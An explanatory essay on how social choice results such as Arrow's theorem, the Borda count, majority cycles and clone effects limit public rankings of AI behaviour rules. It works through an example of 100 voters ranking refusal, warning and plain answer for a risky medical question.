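# Social choice limits on public rankings of AI behaviour rules

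## What a public ranking of AI behaviour rules is

In a public ranking of AI behaviour rules, members of the public rank several rules from best to worst, and an organiser combines their answers into one collective ranking. Each rule states how an AI system should act in a class of cases. The subject belongs partly to AI governance, because it concerns who sets the rules for systems that very many people use, and partly to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

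AI companies currently write the rules for their own systems. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Microsoft issued a code of conduct in September 2026. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outsiders, including a California judge and a Vatican official. But one of its reviewers, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, told an audience that the company openly concedes its document is not a constitution in the legal sense of coming from the governed, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

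OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields like mathematics, where success has an objective test, but that intelligence alone cannot determine which trade-offs to make between values. This is a reason to ask the public, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done. For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and wrote new ones, and Anthropic trained a research model on those that won broad agreement. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four sample responses to each prompt they saw, and OpenAI used disagreements between their rankings and its Model Spec to propose amendments.

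A public ranking of AI behaviour rules combines people's preferences openly. Developers also combine preferences without holding a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning a language model, annotators typically pick the better of two responses, and a program fits one set of scores to all their answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators disagree about good behaviour, rather than make mistakes, fitting the scores is a way of combining their preferences. They add that a constitution also results from combining preferences.

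### Options, voters and uses

The options in a ranking can be written statements. In June 2023, for the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". The top-ranked ending was about avoiding overreliance on systems that neither the public nor researchers fully understand. This is more a concern than an instruction, so somebody would still have to turn it into a rule that a model could follow.

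Options can also be sample responses, each standing for the rule that would produce it. OpenAI's Model Spec uses responses this way, illustrating some rules with a short prompt, one reply that complies and one that does not. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply sets out a plan, and the other opens with ethical questions for the founder. Someone who prefers the first reply has probably voted for a rule against unrequested moralising, but they may only have liked the plan's layout.

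*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that citizens could also choose among whole constitutions. Nothing fixes the list of alternatives for an AI system in advance, whereas the candidates in an election are easy to list. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), the alternatives might in principle be every possible setting of a network's parameters, all possible responses to a prompt, or probability distributions over responses. Nobody could rank every parameter setting, and choosing a distribution would mean that the model answers a contested question differently on different occasions.

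A ranking makes most sense when the assistant can follow only one of the options in a given case. "Be honest" and "be accessible to people with disabilities" do not compete in this way, so ranking them can only show which should yield if they ever conflict. Ranking also differs from deciding which behaviours to permit, which *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies under the name of collective consent. In its model, each voter reports how much she values every option and which options she finds acceptable. All the options may pass, or none, whereas a ranking has to put one first even if most people find it hard to accept.

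Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ideally everyone the system will affect should vote, with someone to represent small children and animals. In practice an organiser recruits a sample, and how they recruit affects who votes. Anthropic admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because in pilots without that filter confused participants submitted off-topic statements. OpenAI required its participants to read English. Frazier proposes a representative body of 100 randomly selected citizens, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on how AI works.

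The result may not bind anyone. Before the 2023 exercise on AI risks, OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", joining a roundtable and responding to the findings, but it did not promise to adopt them. In its own study two years later, it reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. Frazier's council would have more force, because a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of three constitutions the council selected. The method of counting votes matters more when a ranking more directly determines what a model does, because different methods can produce different results from the same votes.

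### One hundred voters and three rules

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to treat a medical condition at home using a legal but risky method. The assistant can refuse (R), answer with a warning (W) or answer without one (A). Each of 100 voters ranks these three behaviour rules, and the voters fall into three groups.

| Group | Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
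| 1 | 40 | R | W | A |
| 2 | 35 | W | A | R |
| 3 | 25 | A | R | W |

Group 1 cares most about preventing injury. Its members think that people who treat themselves may be frightened or badly informed, so the assistant should leave the matter to a doctor. If it does answer, they would rather it include a warning than not. Group 2 thinks that adults should be free to take risks with their own bodies but ought to know what the risks are. Its members consider a refusal the worst outcome, because the person may go ahead anyway and know less. Group 3 also wants adults to decide for themselves, but its members prefer a refusal to an answer full of warnings. They find the warnings condescending, while a refusal is at least short and leaves the user free to look elsewhere.

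Each of these views has some support in the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh how severe a possible harm is and how vulnerable the people involved are, which are group 1's concerns. When a person has decided to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should respect the decision, which is close to W. The constitution's list of faults to avoid includes refusing a reasonable request over unlikely harms, which is group 2's complaint. It also includes giving excessive warnings and moralising to people who have not asked for ethical guidance, which is what group 3 objects to.

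The full set of individual rankings that voters hand in is the profile. Three options allow six strict orders, and a real profile would probably contain all six, but three are enough here. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns every profile into one collective ranking. (It is a rule for counting votes, and shares only a word with the behaviour rules on the ballot.)

An obvious way to start is to take the options two at a time and ask which of the two more voters prefer.

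| Contest | Group 1 (40) | Group 2 (35) | Group 3 (25) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R against W | R | W | R | R wins, 65 to 35 |
| W against A | W | W | A | W wins, 75 to 25 |
| A against R | R | A | A | A wins, 60 to 40 |

So one majority prefers refusing to warning, another prefers warning to answering plainly, and another prefers answering plainly to refusing. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and no ranking of the three options can agree with all three votes. No option beats both of the others in head-to-head majority votes, so there is also no Condorcet winner. Whichever rule the organiser declares best, a majority would prefer another. If the organiser chooses R, 60 voters would prefer A. If the choice is W, 65 would prefer R, and if it is A, 75 would prefer W.

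Each of the 100 voters is consistent: none prefers R to W and W to A, yet A to R. The circle comes from combining three majorities that have different members. Groups 1 and 3 supply the 65 votes for R over W, groups 1 and 2 the 75 for W over A, and groups 2 and 3 the 60 for A over R. Every voter belongs to exactly two of these majorities, which is why they add up to 200. Asking people to think harder would remove the circle only if some of them changed their rankings.

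Some aggregation rules give an order anyway. The Borda count, which takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, another Frenchman of the eighteenth century, gives an option one point for each option a voter places below it, then adds the points. With three options a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place nothing:

- W: 40 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 25 × 0 = 110
- R: 40 × 2 + 35 × 0 + 25 × 1 = 105
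- A: 40 × 0 + 35 × 1 + 25 × 2 = 85

The collective ranking is then W, R, A, so the assistant would answer with a warning, although 65 of the 100 voters would rather it refused. W ranks first because its large win over the plain answer outweighs its loss to refusal. An option's Borda score equals the total votes it gets in its head-to-head contests. W gets 35 votes against R and 75 against A, for a score of 110, while R gets 65 against W and 40 against A, for a score of 105.

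AI development already uses counts of this kind, sometimes under other names. In *CoVal*, a follow-up to OpenAI's study, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built a crowd ranking of responses by averaging the positions people gave them. When everyone ranks the same full list, this method gives the Borda order, which here is W, R, A, with average positions of 1.90, 1.95 and 2.15. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score as the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers an option to a randomly drawn rival. This is 55 per cent for W, 52.5 for R and 42.5 for A. They show that standard reward learning, the step that fits scores to annotators' comparisons, ranks responses in the Borda order if the data are unlimited and the model can give each response any score. A developer may therefore be using something close to a Borda count without having chosen it.

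The ballots do not establish that the Borda count is the right method. Counting only first choices would put R on top with 40. Conitzer and colleagues construct an example with 23 voters and three options, also with a majority cycle, in which three well-known aggregation rules produce three different winners.

Anyone who runs or judges a ranking like this needs to know what the theorems of social choice theory imply for the result. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Every method therefore fails at least one condition, and the organiser has to know which one the chosen method gives up.

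Sorting the voters into clusters, groups of people with similar answers, does not remove the cycle if the assistant needs one default for everybody. In the example, everyone in a cluster submits the same ranking, so there is no conflict within clusters. Group 1 wants R, group 2 wants W and group 3 wants A. But someone still has to combine the clusters' rankings, and those are the same three rankings that produced the cycle. Clusters are also harder to identify in a real exercise, where an analyst has to infer them from much messier answers.

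## What Arrow's theorem rules out

Pairwise majority voting gives the 100 voters a cycle, and the Borda count puts a warning first although 65 of them would rather have a refusal. Arrow wanted to know whether any other method would do better. Instead of testing methods one by one, he listed properties that a good method should have and worked out which methods have all of them. With at least three options and at least two (but finitely many) voters, no method of combining rankings meets all five of these conditions:

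- It accepts every profile, whatever rankings the voters hand in.
- It always returns a complete and transitive ranking. Complete means that it compares every two options, though it may place them level. Transitive means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.
- It satisfies the Pareto condition: if every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
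- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short: the collective order of x and y depends only on how voters order x and y.
- It has no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others say.

Arrow regarded these conditions as value judgements rather than self-evident truths, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). An organiser can therefore accept the proof and still decide not to require one of the conditions.

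### What each condition asks of an organiser

Arrow wanted a method that accepts every profile because people usually have to agree on the method before they know how anyone will vote. An organiser who waits for the ballots can pick the method that gives the result she wants. With the 100 voters, she could count first choices to get R or use the Borda count to get W. Sometimes a method can safely exclude some profiles. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for example, it need not handle someone who prefers a smaller slice. It is harder to say in advance which rankings of AI behaviour rules will never occur. An organiser might have assumed that anyone who wants a plain answer would settle for an answer with a warning, but the voters in group 3 would not.

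A complete ranking tells a developer what to fall back on if the top option turns out to be illegal or unworkable. Transitivity matters because without it the result can depend on the order of the votes, a reason Arrow gave in 1963. Suppose the 100 voters choose between two of the options R, W and A, and the winner then faces the third. Whoever sets the order can make any of the three win. If the voters start with R and W, R wins and then loses to A. If they start with W and A, W wins and then loses to R. If they start with A and R, A wins and then loses to W.

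The Pareto condition is a weak requirement. If all 100 voters preferred W to A, it would be odd to publish a ranking with A above W. The actual voters are not unanimous about any pair, so every possible ranking of the three rules satisfies the condition.

Independence is harder to judge. The Borda count violates it, as a small change to the ballots shows. In the original profile, W scores 110 and R scores 105. Suppose six members of group 3 swap their first two choices, from A, R, W to R, A, W. R gains six points and overtakes W by 111 to 110. The collective order of refusing and warning has flipped because six people changed their minds about answering plainly, even though every voter still ranks R and W in the same order as before and the vote between them is still 65 to 35.

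Those six people may also have swapped their choices on purpose. Members of group 3 prefer R to W, so they get a result they prefer by pretending to like R best. This is one argument for independence, because methods that violate it tend to reward voters who misreport their preferences. A second, practical argument is that if the order of two rules depends only on what people think of those two, an organiser can settle it by asking about nothing else.

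The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects to independence because the alternatives it excludes are often relevant in the ordinary sense. Whether Americans preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush in 2000 should not depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, but independence also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. In the medical example, group 2 places A between W and R. This suggests that its members object to refusals quite strongly, since they prefer even a plain answer to a refusal. The Borda count violates independence by using that information.

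Independence compares two preference profiles over the same list of options. It is easily mistaken for a condition about removing options. Arrow himself illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the vote, although that example removes an option and leaves everyone's preferences unchanged.

A dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the opinions of whoever sits next to him. Zelig is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows others. A dictator cannot be powerless in this way when the method must handle every possible combination of rankings, because she then gets her way even when everyone else disagrees. For example, if ninety-nine voters wanted the assistant to give a warning and the dictator wanted it to refuse, it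 would refuse.

### Why the conditions conflict

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a proof that needs no mathematical background. The proof starts with a method that accepts every profile, always returns a complete and transitive ranking, and satisfies both Pareto and independence. It then shows that some voter must be a dictator.

If every voter puts W either first or last, the collective ranking must also put W first or last, even if the voters split evenly. Suppose it did not. Then some option R would rank at least as high as W, and W would rank at least as high as another option A. Now suppose every voter who prefers R to A swaps those two and leaves W where it is. Because W is at one end of every ballot, the swaps don't change any voter's order of R and W, or of W and A. By independence, R still ranks at least as high as W, and W at least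 as high as A, so by transitivity R ranks at least as high as A. But every voter now prefers A to R, so by Pareto A must rank above R, which is a contradiction.

Next, suppose every voter puts W last. By Pareto, W is last in the collective ranking too. The voters then move W from last to first, one at a time in a fixed order. Once they have all done so, W is first in the collective ranking, again by Pareto. At each step, every voter has W first or last, so the collective ranking does too. W must therefore jump from last to first in the collective ranking when one particular voter, called the pivotal voter, moves it.

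She decides between R and A. Suppose she prefers R to A, while the others order R and A as they please, and consider these ballots:

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of her in the line | W | R or A | A or R |
| The pivotal voter | R | W | A |
| Behind her in the line | R or A | A or R | W |

Between R and W, the voters ahead of her prefer W, while she and those behind her prefer R. Opinion on this pair was the same just before she moved W, when the collective ranking put W last, so by independence R ranks above W. Between W and A, she and the voters ahead of her prefer W, while those behind her prefer A. Opinion on this pair was the same just after she moved W, when the collective ranking put W first, so by independence W ranks above A. By transitivity, R ranks above A, whatever the other 99 voters think of R and A. Independence also means that nobody's opinion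 of W, including hers, affects how R and A are ranked, so the collective ranking puts R above A whenever she does. The same argument with R and A exchanged shows that it puts A above R whenever she does.

We still have to show that she also decides the pairs that include W. Repeating the argument with A in the role of W gives us a voter who decides between R and W. This voter must be the same woman, because the collective order of R and W changed when she alone moved W to the top of her ballot, which could not have happened if someone else decided that pair. Repeating the argument with R in the role of W shows in the same way that she decides between W and A, so she decides every pair and is a dictator.

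D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, takes any non-dictatorial method that meets Pareto and independence and constructs a profile on which it contradicts itself. For three voters and three options, there are more than 10^168 ways to assign a ranking to every profile. Arrow's conditions reduce these to eight candidates. Three are dictatorships, one follows the majority on each pair, one follows the minority unless the voters are unanimous, and three contradict a chosen voter unless everyone agrees with her. D'Antoni then finds a profile on which each of the five non-dictatorial candidates contradicts itself. For the majority method, that profile produces the familiar cycle.

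Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, proves that, for rankings without ties, Pareto and independence together require the collective ranking in every profile to match at least one voter's ranking. The Borda count ranked the three rules W, R, A, a ranking that none of the 100 voters submitted. Since the Borda count always returns an order and respects unanimous preferences, it must violate independence. Bonifacio also explains that Arrow's theorem needs a finite number of voters because, in an infinite population, every profile can have a matching voter without any one voter being the dictator for all profiles.

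### Giving up one condition

Every method of combining rankings gives up at least one of the five conditions. Nobody recommends a dictator, so an organiser has to give up at least one of the other four or replace rankings with a ballot that collects more information.

An organiser can drop the requirement that a voting method handle every profile if she has reason to think that voters' rankings share a structure. With single-peaked preferences, for example, the options lie on one line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting on pairs then always gives an order. But voters' rankings may not have this structure. The 100 voters' cycle proves that their preferences are not single-peaked on any line.

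Weakening the transitivity requirement gains little. Suppose the organiser requires strict collective preferences to be transitive but not ties, so that x can tie with y, and y with z, while x ranks above z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other requirements stay in place, every such method has an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they all agree and can each veto any strict preference that goes against their own. The fairest oligarchy includes everybody. But the 100 voters don't all agree on how to rank any two of the rules, so at least one voter would veto each strict preference, and all three rules would tie.

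Accepting an incomplete ranking is more promising. According to a student essay by aashishreddy, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Korinek and Balwit argue for this in a 2024 handbook chapter, *Aligned with Whom?* They suggest that an AI system could follow the comparisons on which society broadly agrees, such as the importance of avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where people disagree. An organiser could produce an incomplete ranking by publishing only comparisons that at least 75 per cent of voters support. She can then report that W ranks above A and say nothing about R. A threshold above two-thirds can never give a cycle among three options, because each voter can support at most two of the cycle's three comparisons. More options require a higher threshold, which must be above 90 per cent to exclude a cycle through ten rules. The drawback is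 that the ranking gives the least guidance on the questions that divide people most, and in this case it leaves open whether the assistant should refuse.

Developers may drop the Pareto condition without noticing. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) describes the methods that remain without it, again for rankings without ties. In these methods, the options fall into fixed tiers, and those in a higher tier always rank above those in a lower one. A tier with three or more options has a dictator, or a voter whose ranking the method always reverses. For a tier of two, voters can use a majority vote or almost any other method. A developer who decides in advance that A must come last, and lets the public vote on the rest, is using a method of this kind. It avoids the cycle, and R beats W by 65 to 35, but A would stay last even if all 100 voters put it first. Choosing which option comes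 last also gives the developer a good deal of control over the winner. With R last, W would beat A by 75 to 25, and with W last, A would beat R by 60 to 40.

Most familiar voting methods violate independence. The Borda count violates it but satisfies Arrow's other four conditions. It also treats all voters equally, which is a stronger guarantee than having no dictator. However, the order of two rules can depend on how voters rank other rules, and some voters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

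Finally, voters can report more than a ranking. If they grade each option on a shared scale, such as terrible to excellent, an organiser can rank the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this method satisfies versions of all five conditions restated for grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the improvement depends on people using the grades in a similar way. If their standards for "good" can differ without limit, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies. Numerical measures of satisfaction likewise help only if one person's numbers are comparable with another's.

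### Whether failures could be rare

Arrow proved only that any method that meets the other conditions and has no dictator fails to produce a ranking for at least one profile. With 100 voters and three options, there are 6^100 profiles without ties, or about 6.5 × 10^77. If the method failed on only one of them, an organiser would almost certainly never see it. The organiser might then keep independence and hope that the pairwise results form a ranking.

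*A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (Kalai, 2002) showed that, for an important class of methods, intransitive results can be very rare only if the method is close to a dictatorship. These methods decide each pair of options separately (independence) and treat all options alike (neutrality). Kalai considered three options and assumed that each voter independently picks one of the six strict rankings with equal probability. He proved that there is a constant K such that, if the chance of an intransitive result is below ε, the method gives a different result from some dictatorship in less than a share Kε of cases. (A method that always reverses one voter's ranking counts as a dictatorship here.) K does not depend on the number of voters, so recruiting a million people instead of 100 does not remove this limit.

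The idea behind the proof is quite simple. Record each voter's opinion on a pair of options as +1 or −1, and the collective result likewise. One can write any neutral method of this kind as a weighted sum of single votes plus terms that multiply several votes together, and the squares of all the weights add up to 1. Let w be the part of that total that belongs to single votes. Kalai's formula implies that the chance of an intransitive result is at least

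(2/9) × (1 − w).

If the method fails in at most one case in 1,000, w must be at least 0.9955, so the method is very nearly a weighted sum of individual votes. But the collective result must be +1 or −1, and a sum spread over many voters would take many values in between. The sum can stay close to +1 or −1 only if one voter has nearly all the weight.

This theorem needs neutrality because, as Mossel points out, a method that nearly always puts one particular option on top will seldom produce a cycle, even if nobody is close to being a dictator. He proved a version for all methods that satisfy independence, with any number of options. If such a method is almost always transitive, it must be close to a dictatorship or a method with fixed tiers, which are the only methods that are always transitive. Filmus (2026) explains in *Classification aggregation* that one has to exclude nearly constant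 methods somehow, because a method that always gives the same ranking is never inconsistent.

Mossel's guarantee was extremely weak. It ensured only that a method at distance ε from the always-transitive ones fails with probability at least exp(−C/ε^21), where C is a constant. For ε = 0.1, the exponent is −C times 10^21. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) raised the minimum for three options to a constant times ε³ and showed that it cannot be much higher. A method that is not neutral can therefore fail less often than a neutral one at the same distance, but the minimum still does not shrink as the number of voters grows.

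The quantitative theorems rule out a neutral method that decides each pair separately, works for almost any public, and is not close to a dictatorship. They do not predict how often a real ranking of AI behaviour rules will contain a cycle. Kalai assumes that every ranking is equally likely. Mossel allows some rankings to be more likely than others, but only if each is as likely as its exact reverse. Real opinion is seldom so balanced. For example, 40 of the 100 voters rank the rules R, W, A, and none rank them A, W, R. If most voters share one ranking, majority voting always returns it. The theorems also assume independence, so they do not apply to the Borda count, which never returns a cycle.

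### What follows for AI

Political theorists disagreed about the meaning of Arrow's theorem long before anyone applied it to AI. William Riker and his followers took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others replied that no voting method should have to meet all of Arrow's conditions. Researchers who apply the theorem to language models disagree in similar ways.

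Mishra's position in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) is closer to Riker's. He argues that even if the annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback represented users perfectly, no unique voting rule for training a model would respect democratic norms, by which he means treating every annotator equally. He recommends that developers publish their voting rule, ideally in the model's documentation, and build systems for particular groups of users instead of one system for everyone.

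This conclusion combines two separate claims. The first is that no voting rule is uniquely correct. Mishra's own illustration supports this, using the three rankings from the medical example but with 30, 45 and 25 per cent of voters in groups 1, 2 and 3. W has the most first choices. But if the organiser eliminates A, which has the fewest, and transfers its votes to those voters' second choice, R wins by 55 to 45. The winner depends on the method, which is a good reason to publish it. An organiser could discover this without Arrow's theorem, by counting the same ballots both ways.

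Arrow did not prove the other claim, that no voting rule is democratic at all. Equal treatment of voters is not one of his conditions, and many methods provide it. The Borda count ignores who cast which ballot, always returns a ranking and respects unanimity. Of Arrow's conditions, it violates only independence. Mishra's argument therefore works only if independence is a democratic norm, and he does not argue that it is. He correctly notes that having no dictator is a weak requirement, since two annotators who held all the power between them would satisfy it. But requiring more equality would not rule out the Borda count, which already gives everyone the same weight.

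Mishra's recommendation to build systems for narrower groups does not follow directly from Arrow's theorem either, because the theorem applies to groups as small as two voters. A smaller group escapes the problem only if its members' preferences are more alike, which would need to be checked. His stronger claim, that a system trained by democratic methods must violate some users' private preferences, comes from Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights.

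Conitzer and colleagues draw the opposite lesson to Mishra's from Arrow's theorem, though they mention him only in a footnote and do not answer him in detail. They take the theorem as a reason to weaken independence. Anyone who combines rankings and wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes has to let the collective order of two options depend partly on preferences about other options. Many methods then become available, and social choice theorists have studied their advantages and drawbacks for decades. Conitzer and colleagues also note that a similar theorem applies when the goal is only to choose a winner, so an organiser cannot avoid the problem by publishing only the top-ranked rule.

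This inference holds if voters report only rankings and the method must accept whatever they report. Many developers already give up independence, since standard reward learning works much like a Borda count. But weakening independence leaves open which of the remaining methods to use, and for the 100 voters that choice determines whether the assistant refuses or answers with a warning. Voters can also still misreport their rankings, as the six voters from group 3 show.

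In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) question how directly the theorem applies to language models. In an election, every voter can rank all the candidates. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, each annotator compares only a few of the possible responses, and the method must also score responses nobody has seen. They call it naive to conclude from Arrow that democracy based on direct public input is untenable, because the desirable conditions depend on the decision. They restate several conditions to apply to scores instead of winners, but independence is not among them, and they do not prove that any method satisfies a full set.

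Arrow's theorem applies directly to a public ranking of a few written rules, because the list is fixed and everyone can rank all of it. Reward learning differs from this setting, but some of the differences do not avoid the theorem. Having more options does not help, since a conflict over three of them remains when there are millions. Producing scores does not help either, because scores always put options in a transitive order, so a method that computes them from rankings alone has to break one of the other conditions.

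The way Dai and Fleisig model preferences looks like a more likely escape. They describe each response by a list of features and suppose that each annotator gives every feature a weight. A response's score for that annotator is the sum of its features times the weights. If this excluded enough profiles, Arrow's theorem would no longer apply. But two features are enough to recreate the cycle. Give each response one point if it contains the information the user wants and one point if it is free of warnings. R then has only the second point, W only the first, and A both. The following weights produce exactly the rankings of the three groups:

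| Group | Voters | Weight on information | Weight on no warnings | Score of R | Score of W | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | 35 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 25 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Using the scores themselves, which contain more information than rankings, offers a way around Arrow's theorem. Dai and Fleisig redefine a Condorcet winner so that one response beats another if its average score across the population is higher. Averages cannot form a cycle, they respect unanimity, and the order of two responses depends only on the scores of those two. In the example, the averages are 0.15 for W, −0.10 for A and −0.25 for R, so the order is W, A, R. This is no longer majority rule, since W ranks above R even though 65 of the 100 voters prefer R.

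The averages depend on how much people care compared with one another, which rankings don't record. If the members of group 1 cared three times as much as the table assumes, all their weights would triple. Everyone's ranking would stay the same, but the averages would become −1.05 for R, −1.45 for W and −2.50 for A, and refusal would move from last place to first. Pairwise comparisons don't provide the missing information either, because an annotator who picks the better of two responses reports only which one she prefers.

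## Drawing up the list of candidate rules

Arrow's theorem takes the list of options as given, but somebody has to write that list, and their choices can change the result even if no voter's preferences change. For the 100 voters, the Borda count ranks the warning (W) first, refusal (R) second and the plain answer (A) last. Suppose the organiser leaves A off the ballot, perhaps because it looks unpopular or because the company's lawyers dislike it. R then beats W by 65 to 35, because W's Borda lead over R depended on its large win over A.

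The same trick works on other methods. The organiser can make any option in a three-way cycle win, just as they can by fixing one option in last place, if the method follows the majority when two options are left. Most methods meet this condition.

She can also add options. Suppose she splits refusal into two rules, a plain refusal (R) and the same refusal with an apology (R′), and every voter ranks R′ directly below R. With four options, a first place is worth three points:

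- R: 40 × 3 + 35 × 1 + 25 × 2 = 205
- W: 40 × 1 + 35 × 3 + 25 × 0 = 145
- A: 40 × 0 + 35 × 2 + 25 × 3 = 145
- R′: 40 × 2 + 35 × 0 + 25 × 1 = 105

R now wins easily. It gains 100 points because everyone prefers it to R′, while W gains only 35, from the voters who prefer it to R′. Even if the copy were as good as the original and voters split evenly between the two refusals, R and R′ would score 155 each, still ahead of W. If the organiser instead added two copies of A, ranked directly below it, A would win with 285 points to W's 260.

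Voting theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Clones help an option under the Borda count, but they can hurt it under other methods. If the organiser counts only first choices, R leads with 40. If half of group 1 then moves to R′, the two refusals get 20 votes each and W wins with 35. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a Chinese restaurant has 52 per cent support against an Indian one, but loses once somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options.

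### Where near-duplicates come from

Clones are common among AI responses, though rare among restaurants. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer to a given prompt. An organiser who samples it repeatedly gets the same answer in different words, in a different order or at a different length. The number of versions of each answer on the ballot then depends partly on the model and on how the organiser filters its output.

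In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Using several models added less variety than one might expect, because different models' responses to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

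These scores overstate the duplication. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of response pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. But some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 750 metaphors about time by content, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so an organiser can reduce the problem by asking for different views. OpenAI did this in its 2025 study, where three of the four responses to each prompt were meant to represent different realistic opinions.

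Members of the public also repeat one another, often because they cannot see what others have written. *CoVal* describes a study in which participants rated ready-made criteria for a good response and could add their own, but did not see one another's additions. For a question about universal basic income, the resulting list included separate requests for pilot studies and research, places that had tried the policy, historical examples, and statistics from other countries. Anyone ranking that list would rank much the same idea four times.

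The nearest evidence about ballots is in *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026), which analyses 2,581 small votes in which five people ranked four statements on topics such as climate change. A language model had written the statements from the participants' opinions. In 36.5 per cent of the votes, at least one pair of statements were perfect clones, meaning that all five people ranked them next to each other, compared with 17.3 per cent for random rankings. This doesn't prove that the statements said the same thing, because if all five people submit the same ranking, every pair of neighbours counts as clones, whatever their content. In 1,070 Scottish local elections, which had far more voters, Delemazure found no perfect clones, even among candidates of the same party.

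### Correcting for similar options

Some voting methods are immune to perfect clones. One is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. Near-clones are harder to deal with. Delemazure considers the requirement that, if one of two near-clones wins, the other should win when the first is removed. He shows that no method that follows the majority between two options can always meet it. Take 101 voters and three options:

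| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | x | y | z |
| 50 | z | y | x |
| 1 | x | z | y |

All voters rank y and z next to each other, and all but one rank x and y next to each other. If x wins, y should win once x is removed, but z beats y by 51 to 50. If y wins, z should win once y is removed, but x beats z by 51 to 50. If z wins, y should win once z is removed, but x beats y by 51 to 50. Adding more voters to the two large groups can make x and y arbitrarily close to perfect clones, but the contradiction remains.

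This requirement is rather strict, but in practice methods that are immune to perfect clones still meet it more often. In the votes on model-written statements, Delemazure examined pairs of statements that at least 80 per cent of voters, but not all, ranked next to each other. Instant runoff met the requirement for 85 per cent of these pairs and the Borda count for 71 per cent.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define near-duplicates by their content instead of by the ballots. Each option is a point in a space, and similar options lie close together. A method that scores options is robust to approximate clones if, for every list and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an option within ε of an existing one has only small effects:

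- The existing option and its near-copy receive scores within δ of each other.
- No existing option's score changes by more than δ.

This is stronger than a guarantee about the winner because it protects all the scores. Standard reward learning, which ranks responses much as the Borda count does, lacks this protection. In one experiment, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Reward learning scored romantic descriptions highest at first, but scored descriptions of art highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. The experiment shows that duplicates can change what a developer rewards, but it didn't measure how often this happens with real annotators.

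Their correction gives each option a weight w, equal to the share of the whole space that lies closer to that option than to any other on the list. An option in a crowded area therefore counts for less. The corrected method ranks options by a weighted version of the Borda score:

score(x) = sum over all options y of w(y) × the share of people who prefer x to y.

Suppose R, W and A each have a weight of one-third, and an option's contest with itself counts as a tie. As percentages, W scores (35 + 75 + 50) / 3 = 53.3 and R scores (65 + 40 + 50) / 3 = 51.7. If R′ joins the list and takes half of R's weight, and voters split evenly between the two refusals, these scores stay the same and W still wins.

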